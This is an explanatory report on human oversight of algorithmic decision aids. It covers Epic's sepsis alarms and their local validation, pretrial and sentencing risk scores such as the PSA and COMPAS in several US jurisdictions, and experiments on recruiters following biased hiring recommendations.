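Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher threshold, and that each hospital had to tune the alarm before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

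The company is right that the threshold is a choice, and that a higher one means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine used it. The choice of threshold also can't explain the poor area under the curve, which covers every possible threshold. For each of the 183 patients, the hospital would have had to deal with about 38 flagged patients.

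Epic also argued that the alarm saved lives, citing a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked it to a 4% reduction in mortality among sepsis patients. A before-and-after study of the same model by Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital, but Dutta and colleagues explain why such results can mislead. When a hospital starts a campaign against sepsis, staff look harder for it and diagnose milder cases. Those patients rarely die, so the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if the alarm saves nobody.

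*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, including those for sepsis, readmission and missed appointments, performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than the company had reported.

### The rebuilt model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees, as Rotterdam's welfare model does. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires both signs of organ failure and orders for cultures and antibiotics. Hospitals can refit it to data from their own past patients.

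The first published independent test, by Currey and Tarabichi in 2025, covered 35,076 visits to the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor patients. The new version had an area under the curve of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had refitted it. They set the threshold at each site so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases. The false alarm figures below are calculated from the rates they published.

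| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold that caught 60% | False alarms per 1,000 stays | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | about 160 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | about 110 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | about 60 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | about 40 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. At Michigan it caught 60% of cases, while the first version had caught a third in 2018 and 2019 with about as many false alarms. However, the two tests defined sepsis differently. The new version also relied much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first relevant order, the area under the curve fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors.

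The thresholds are the best argument for local validation. A score of 14 at Michigan served the same purpose as a score of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold. Hospitals also shouldn't look only at the area under the curve. MetroHealth had the highest value of the four, but only one in five of its alerts was right, because sepsis was rarest there.

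These figures also overstate the alarm's performance somewhat. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there. The alerts were also live during the test. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions.

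It is less clear whether refitting caused the improvement. Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, ran the new version without refitting it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an area of 0.86 there, in the middle of the range for the four refitted sites. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the refitted and unrefitted versions on the same patients.

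Many hospitals still use the version that did so badly in Michigan. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were using the original model, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Alert fatigue

When most alarms are false, staff stop responding to them, which is called alert fatigue. It leads to the opposite mistake from automation bias, because people ignore the machine even when it is right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, partly because of their workload.

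The usual way of testing an alarm misses much of this burden. Most researchers count each stay once, by its highest score, so a patient without sepsis whose score crosses the threshold ten times counts as one false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the results both ways for 31,951 stays. Counting by stay gave 6 false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the ratio rose to 24 to 1 and the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hourly method also depends on choices, such as how far ahead to look, but it is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

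Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but could not make them more accurate. At Tufts, a simulation of the same rule cut the area under the curve to 0.53. According to the researchers, patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, so the alarm is muted when the danger is real. The safety of muting probably depends on how early sepsis tends to develop at a given hospital, so it also needs to be tested locally.

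### TREWS and the question of benefit

A sepsis alarm's accuracy matters only if patients do better. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, with continuing advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at a 285-bed community hospital, where it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. With TREWS, a clinician evaluates each alert and confirms it if sepsis seems likely.

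In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published results for 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients.

This is encouraging, but it can't prove that TREWS saved anyone, because the alerts that got a prompt response weren't chosen at random. Despite its title, Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains that patients with unanswered alerts may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, which could make them more likely to die with or without an alarm.

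An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the alarm has no effect on mortality. On quiet shifts, staff confirm 80 of 100 alerts promptly, and 14% of the patients die. On busy shifts, they confirm only 30 of 100 promptly, and 20% die. Across both shifts, about 15.6% of patients with a prompt confirmation die, compared with 18.7% of the rest, so the alarm would appear to cut mortality by about three percentage points. Adams's team adjusted for many such factors, but how stretched a ward is at a given moment is hard to measure. Their comparison also provides little evidence about whether having TREWS is better than not having it, because every patient in it had an alert.

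A randomised trial would settle the matter, but such trials are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covers 11 studies, of which only three examined what happened to patients or their care rather than accuracy alone. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. This result shows that an alarm can speed up treatment, but not that it saves lives.

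A system that works well at Johns Hopkins also needs testing at any other hospital that uses it. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to bring an earlier Hopkins score to a hospital in Utrecht. They report in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* that they had trouble with the patients it covered, the data it needed and the outcome it predicted. Epic's model had much the same problems in Michigan.

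### What a local test should contain

Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals, set a good template by testing Epic's new version before deciding whether to use it. The group fitted the model to about 250,000 of its own patient encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it ran the model silently on 198,494 new encounters, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Alerts that clinicians never see can't annoy them, harm patients or influence the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

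The group tested the model against three definitions of sepsis and checked a random sample of 35 records by hand. The model's area under the curve was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 for the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. A hospital should therefore decide which patients it wants to find before it sees the results, because otherwise it may be tempted to pick the definition that makes the product look best.

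The average also depends on which patients it includes. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below seriously ill patients. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the area was only 0.75. Dutta and colleagues broke down the results by ward, type of hospital, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no changes from week to week. Like Kamran's team, they recalculated the results using only scores from before doctors acted. For Sepsis-3, excluding scores after a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics made no difference, but excluding those after the first lactate test reduced the area to 0.75.

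That last check will matter more with newer models. Dutta and colleagues expect future versions to improve by using language models to extract information from doctors' notes, such as a suspicion of infection. This could help when one clinician has written down a concern that others haven't seen. It could also bring back label leakage, since a model that uses a doctor's written suspicion may look accurate without adding any new information.

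Finally, a hospital needs results at the threshold it would use. At the score that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the alarm caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the flagged encounters were sepsis cases. Managers can compare the number of flagged encounters with the number of nurses available to check patients. They should also decide in advance what result would make them reject the alarm or switch it off. If they adopt it, they could introduce it ward by ward in random order to test whether patients benefit.

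### Hospitals too small to test

None of these studies reports what local validation costs, but the main requirements are clearly skilled labour and time. At Mass General Brigham, staff had to match the model's inputs to local records, write the database queries and analyse the results. The silent run took five and a half months, during which even a useful alarm could not have helped patients. Hospitals that already depend on an alarm may not be able to run a silent test. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but could not, because their hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

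Small hospitals also have too few patients to test or fit a model precisely on their own, and money can't fully solve that. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, a US category for small and mostly rural ones, had 102 sepsis cases between them during the test. With about 50 cases, a hospital that measured a sensitivity of 60% could conclude only that the true figure was probably between 47% and 73%. At their rate of admissions, each would need about 20 years to collect the 250,000 encounters that the group used to fit the model.

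Hospitals can share the work of testing. In the four-system test, each site analysed its own records by a common method, and the researchers combined only the results, so no patient data left a hospital. Small hospitals could join such a network, or rely on tests from hospitals with similar patients. Singh has called for more regulatory oversight and more open-source models, which outsiders can test easily. It would also be reasonable to make vendors supply the testing software, since they sell the same product to hundreds of customers.

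Hospitals still have reason to test the second version of Epic's alarm themselves, because the threshold they need differed widely between sites. Epic could argue that such testing is now less needed, since independent tests broadly agreed with its own, which gave an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. But that figure doesn't tell a hospital what threshold to set. Even a very small hospital can check a threshold for itself. Clinicians could run the alarm silently, review the records behind 100 alerts by hand and count how many patients had sepsis. If the true share were 12%, they would usually find between 6 and 18, which is precise enough to tell whether staff could cope. They could then check the few dozen sepsis cases from the same months to see how many the alarm had missed.

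## Risk scores in bail and sentencing: what judges do with them

Risk scores are harder for courts to check than sepsis alarms are for hospitals, which can see what later happened to their patients. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns what that person would have done if released. Courts still provide some of the best evidence on human oversight, because the law leaves the decision to a judge and researchers have compared how judges decide with and without a risk score, including in two randomised trials.

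### Nine facts and a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, a US judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home until the case ends. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or demand cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit first. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. The judge mainly weighs how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime.

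Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges a score for these risks called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and past record, but not race, sex or address. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), which paid for the score, published the formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Each factor adds points according to how strongly it predicted the outcome in past cases. The maximum for missing court is seven points: up to four for missed court dates in the past two years, and one each for an older missed date, an earlier conviction and a charge that was already pending. Someone with two recent missed dates and an earlier conviction has five points.

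Software converts the points into a score from 1 to 6, calculates a separate score from 1 to 6 for new crime, and adds a flag if the risk of violence is high. Each county then uses its own table to turn these results into a recommendation, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different counties. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR, 2022), which supports courts that use the PSA, forbids staff to work out scores by hand and requires them to show the judge all nine facts. The judge can accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

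This system is fairly good by the Blueprint's standards. It has few inputs and a defined goal, and its formula is public, so secrecy is not the reason if judges use it poorly.

### State v. Loomis and its warnings

In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court considered whether judges could use a much less open score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges in La Crosse County, under a deal that let the judge take the dropped charges into account. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps the formula secret. It rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report cautioned that these ratings should not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the judge referred to them when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge the science behind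 a secret formula and because COMPAS took sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected his challenge in *State v. Loomis*. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score "if used properly". They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The trial judge had given such reasons, so the court concluded that the score had not determined the result. COMPAS's owner, equivant, stressed this point in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) put more weight on the court's warnings.

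Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must tell the judge five things:

- The company does not disclose how it calculates the score.
- The score describes groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person as high-risk.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
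- Its designers made it for the corrections department's decisions after sentencing, not for sentencing itself.

In effect, the court found that the tool had not been validated locally and that judges were using it for something other than its original purpose. It required a notice of these problems but let judges keep using the tool.

Critics doubt that the notice changes anything. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" still doesn't know how serious the problem is or how much to discount a score of 8 out of 10. Judges also face pressure to use tools that their own court systems promote as evidence-based. Requiring independent reasons is a weak check, because a judge can find some in nearly every criminal record and list them after deciding based on the score.

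A small study of a different kind of added information had a similar result. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight state judges received PSA reports that also explained how the result would change if a fact about the defendant were different. The judges at first mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones, then ignored them once they understood that they were hypothetical.

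### Kentucky: a recommendation that judges often ignored

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score, and it recommended release without cash bail for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson compared more than a million cases from before and after the law. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only a little. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the increase at four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, and estimated that it would have been 37 points if judges had followed the tool. That estimate is an upper limit at best, since it would have meant releasing practically everyone. The effect also faded as judges returned to their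 old habits, and missed court dates and crime by released defendants went up. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the score from other changes in the same years, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that among defendants with the same moderate score, judges were more likely to reject the lenient recommendation and demand cash bail for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants gained more from the law.

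Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for trends that differed by region. The two results are compatible because Albright studied the initial bail decision rather than who stayed in jail, and some of the gap she found was a difference between regions.

Judges have information that the risk score leaves out, so a difference in how they treat Black and white defendants with the same score does not prove prejudice. The Intercept (2020) describes Demontez Campbell, whom police arrested in Hardin County, Kentucky, about an hour's drive from his home in Louisville. Officials saw the distance as a sign that he might not return to court. Distance is relevant, but it can also act as a proxy, as addresses did in the Dutch welfare models. If police arrest Black defendants far from home more often than white defendants, overrides for distance will fall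 mostly on Black defendants.

Albright later used the same law to study why recommendations influence judges. Kentucky's judges set lenient bail more often for defendants just inside the group that the 2011 recommendation covered than for those just outside it. The judges already had the scores, so the recommendation added no new information about risk. This suggests that it affected more than their predictions.

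Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. People can see a judge's mistake when someone who was released commits a violent crime, but not when someone who was jailed would have been harmless. Following an official recommendation gives the judge some protection from criticism. Doctors who used NarxCare faced the same incentive in reverse, because following a high score protected them and treating the patient's pain did not. Whoever sets the recommendation therefore decides which choice is safer for the official, even if the official keeps full authority to override it.

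### Virginia: judges with another aim

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores but that the policy produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

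When judges overrode the scores, they were systematically lenient with young defendants. Youth raised the score considerably because young people reoffend more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. The judges may therefore have predicted the risk accurately but given it less weight. Measuring their decisions only against future crime would count that choice as a mistake.

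### The outcome that nobody sees

Suppose a judge demands bail from 25 defendants out of 100, and police later arrest 20 of the other 75 for new crimes. At least 20 of the judge's decisions turned out badly. But some of the 25 would not have been arrested again if released without bail, and nobody can tell how many. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study determines which outcomes they can observe.

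The behavior of released defendants is an unreliable guide to what detained defendants would have done if released. The judge may have released some defendants because of something no database records, such as an employer who came to court to vouch for them. Comparing rearrest rates could then make the judge's decisions look better or worse than they were.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial that ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated Public Safety Assessment (PSA) risk scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or record.

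The first analysis covered one year of follow-up for 1,891 people. The judge released 705 people with a score (74%) and 705 people without one (75%) without requiring cash bail. Outcomes were also similar between the two groups.

| Outcome within a year | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 29% | 30% |
| New criminal activity | 28% | 27% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5% | 6% |

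Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

Random assignment lets researchers measure a change in needless bail without observing needless bail itself. The groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Researchers can identify these people only when the judge releases them instead of demanding bail. If the score leads the judge to release more of them, needless bail must fall by the same amount.

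In the published counts, 52.4% of the group without a score were released without bail and committed no recorded new crime, compared with 53.1% of the group with a score, so needless bail fell by 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes amount to about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases. Chance could move this figure by around seven points in either direction, so the raw counts rule out a large improvement but not a modest one.

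In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a more refined version of this method on slightly updated data from the same people, adjusting for factors such as age and criminal record. They found no significant change in the judge's error rate.

### Would the score do better alone?

The score alone did not decide any defendant's case in Dane County. But Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what it would have recommended for every defendant, so they could estimate how it would have performed on its own.

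In the group without a score, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail. Their later behaviour is known, so the researchers could count how often that bail would have been needless. The judge also demanded bail from 89 people for whom the PSA recommended release, and nobody knows what they would have done without bail. A simple solution is to calculate the result twice, assuming first that all 89 would have committed new crimes and then that none would. The true figure must lie between the two results. The researchers used information from both groups to narrow the range further.

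The results favour the judge. Relying on the score alone would have meant substantially more needless bail, particularly for men and non-white defendants, with no clear reduction in releases that led to new crime.

Whether the judge is better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The researchers expressed this as a formula:

total cost = share released who commit a new crime + *w* × share given needless bail

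Here *w* is the harm of one needless bail decision compared with one release that leads to a new crime. For new crime of any kind, the judge alone was clearly better if *w* was at least 1.78. Below that, the results were inconclusive, and the score alone was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also gives results for violent crime. There, the judge alone was better even at a *w* of 0.35, which treats a needless bail decision as only about a third as bad as a release followed by a violent crime.

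The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open large language model from 2024, to decide the same cases using the PSA's inputs. It was harsher than the judge too, and it set unnecessary bail much more often. Llama 3 had none of the judge's other information, and this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Why better agreement did not improve outcomes

Seeing the PSA's recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them from about 70% to 75% of cases. The judge demanded bail more often where the PSA recommended it and less often where it did not, and the two changes cancelled out.

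The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the full 30 months, with a two-year follow-up. It found that giving judges the score moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they had the score, compared with 58% when they did not. Most of the difference came from judges setting small bail amounts instead. Across the whole trial, the score had no significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

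Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. This is a reason to validate even a widely used score locally. The University of New Mexico (2025) carried out such a validation for the whole state.

The other explanation is that bail itself did little. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either decision. If so, even a perfect prediction could not help much.

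A weakness of the trial design is that the same officials saw some cases with a score and others without, so experience with the score could have changed how they handled the cases without one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and shows how these responses can change the effect a trial measures. The simulations are not evidence that the Dane County result is wrong, but they are a good reason to run trials elsewhere.

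### Utah's harsher judges

The same research group ran a trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from it. Utah's judges make the initial decision online, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer can speak. The judges have the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. A person considers each case, but with much less information than the judge in Dane County had.

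The table below compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from their published figures. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge granted release | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge followed advice to release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
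| Judge followed advice against release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended release for about two thirds of people in both Dane County and Utah. Dane County's judge released more than that, and Utah's judges released far fewer. The score therefore made decisions in Utah more lenient, and the increase in the share of people released, from 18% to 24%, is much too large to be chance.

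New crime hardly changed when judges had a score. Weighting the published rates by group size gives a two-year rate of new offences of about 16% without a score and 17% with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Utah is thus the most encouraging case for giving judges a score, although judges there still rejected most of the score's recommendations to release.

Imai and colleagues also argue that a score should help judges predict whether bail would change a defendant's behavior. The PSA estimates only what a defendant will do if released without bail. Some people will commit no crime under either decision, and some will commit one under both. Bail prevents a third group from committing a crime, and it may lead a fourth group to commit one, for instance if someone loses a job while in jail. A judge can't tell from a high PSA score whether bail would prevent a crime, make no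 difference or make matters worse. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would take these differences into account, but they have not built one for courts to use.

### Does discretion correct the score or undo it?

One view is that judges correct a crude formula. Evidence from Dane County supports this, since the judge there imposed less needless bail than following the score would have produced. Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants also fits, because it reflected a legitimate aim that the score did not account for.

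The Utah results provide a little more support. When judges had no PSA score and the PSA would have recommended release, 9.8% of the people they released had a new offence, compared with 14.0% of those who got bail. The judges had apparently picked out a somewhat riskier group for bail. However, part of this gap may reflect differences in PSA scores, because people with different scores can get the same yes-or-no recommendation. And 86% of the people who got bail had no new offence, although bail may have prevented a few offences.

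The opposite view is that judges' discretion wastes any benefit the score offers and reintroduces bias. The main evidence comes from Kentucky, with more from New York City. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025) examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of them. For felonies the share was nearly 80%, but judges followed the recommendation only about half the time in nonviolent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). In Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, Joanna Weill, who worked on the study, says judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant was Black.

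New York's tool predicts only whether people will return to court. Judges who override it in violent cases are probably thinking about danger, which it does not measure. That concern could explain many of the overrides, but it would not necessarily justify them, because New York's bail statute has traditionally directed judges to focus on the risk of missing court. It also would not explain a racial gap between people facing similar charges.

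Much of the conflict between these findings comes from how harsh the judges already were compared with the score. Where judges are harsher, as in Utah, following the score more often means more people are released, but where they are more lenient, as in Dane County, it means more unnecessary bail. Whether overrides are good or bad therefore depends on whether they make decisions harsher or more lenient, and on what happens afterwards. Removing judges from the decision would not reliably reduce racial disparities, because in Dane County relying on the score alone would have been harsher on non-white defendants than the judge was.

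The average effect of giving judges a score seems to be small. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research from several fields and concluded that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. APPR is more positive, pointing out that most studies of places that adopted the PSA found that releases rose but missed court dates and new arrests did not. But those places usually made other improvements at the same time, so the studies can't show how much the score contributed. The randomised trials deserve more weight because they can isolate the score's effect.

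This evidence favours keeping a judge in the decision but checking what the judge does. A court that uses scores should record the direction of every override and the reason for it, then compare defendants of different races who had the same score. It can also follow up people whom judges released against advice. It can't check in the same way on people for whom judges set bail against advice, so it will find mistaken leniency far more easily than mistaken harshness. To measure both, it would have to withhold the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did.

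## Hiring recommendations: experiments on human reviewers

Employers increasingly use software to recommend whom to interview, and most keep a person in the process. In a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Applicants therefore often rely on a recruiter to protect them from a biased system. The recruiter sees the system's recommendation and can ignore it, but may have hundreds of applications and a minute or so for each.

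Two large experiments tested whether a human reviewer removes the bias. In both, the bias affected whom people chose. Reviewers mostly ignored the system in one experiment and followed it almost exactly in the other.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the larger experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. Each added up as many sets of four small numbers as possible in five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to repay. From these results, the researchers knew how well each applicant would perform as an employee or a borrower.

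They used these results to train two kinds of model. The discriminating model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair model left out both characteristics.

In mid-2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a discriminating one. They all knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The models added an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, so a user of the discriminating model might see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". The researchers told those with advice which kind of model they had. The professionals' pay depended partly on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

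Without advice, the professionals chose a woman over a man about 54% of the time, other things being equal. They also tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The people they hired averaged 59 correct sums, no better than if they had chosen at random.

EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, wrote that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Ignoring the advice cost them money. Recruiters with the discriminating model hired people who averaged 60 sums, and following its advice would have raised that average to 65. That gain is probably overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

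The influence was small but enough to change who got chosen. The fair model removed the preference for women. Gaudeul and colleagues say in their detailed analysis that the discriminating model also reduced this preference, but their summary and the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, say that it created a bias against women. The change was clearest among male professionals. The discriminating model also made people less likely to choose Italians.

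The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they rated the two as equally fair. German professionals who used the fair model still favoured German applicants, much as judges in Kentucky rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

### Résumé screeners who followed it closely

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 paper from the University of Washington and Indiana University, gave participants less information about the system and found much more deference. They recruited people online in the United States and had usable data from 528 of them. (That this matches the number of applicants in the European study is a coincidence.)

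In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate had a résumé for a different occupation, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which the participant chose him. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled race. All the candidates were men. The jobs were either well paid, such as construction manager, or poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

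Participants first completed a scenario without advice. They then completed three more in random order, with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers set these recommendations themselves. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and also tested the same bias in the opposite direction. Participants did not know that the study was about bias.

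The table shows how often reviewers chose two white candidates and one other, rather than one white candidate and two others. The figures in brackets show how often the system's recommendations favoured white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Mostly favouring white candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
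| Mostly favouring the other group | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Only white candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Only the other group | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

People showed no significant racial preference when they received no advice or balanced advice. Their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the system's when its advice was moderately biased. They resisted the advice slightly when it was completely one-sided.

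The 90% figure is easy to misread because participants always had to choose at least one candidate from each group. For a high-status job, it means a qualified white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, while an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. Without advice, both had about a 75% chance.

The design also gave reviewers little reason to reject the advice. They had to choose three of four similar candidates, so a recommendation was a quick way to break a tie. The experiment therefore shows that a biased system can decide close calls, which are common in recruitment, but not that reviewers would pass over a clearly better candidate.

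### Deference or shared prejudice?

A reviewer might accept a biased recommendation because they defer to the machine or because they have the same bias. Replacing prejudiced reviewers would help an employer only in the second case.

The American results mostly suggest that people defer to the system. Participants followed it whichever group it favoured, even when it contradicted common stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues also measured participants' prejudices with a questionnaire and an implicit association test, which measures how strongly people link a racial group with high or low status by how quickly they sort words and pictures. Neither these measures nor hiring experience helped to predict participants' choices. Even among people who called the advice poor, the share choosing mostly white candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the system recommended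 only the other group.

The European experiment offers more support for shared prejudice as an explanation. Before seeing any applicants, the professionals had to say which characteristics mattered to them. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. Those who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in their conference paper that people followed the discriminating model more when it matched their own preferences.

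This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Men did respond more than women to a model that favoured men. But the full report says in one place that the model influenced German professionals more, and in another that the change was larger among Italians. Participants' stated preferences had about the same effect on their choices whether they had a fair model, a discriminating model or no model. The simplest reading is that people's own biases and the model's advice each influenced their choices a little, and neither cancelled the other.

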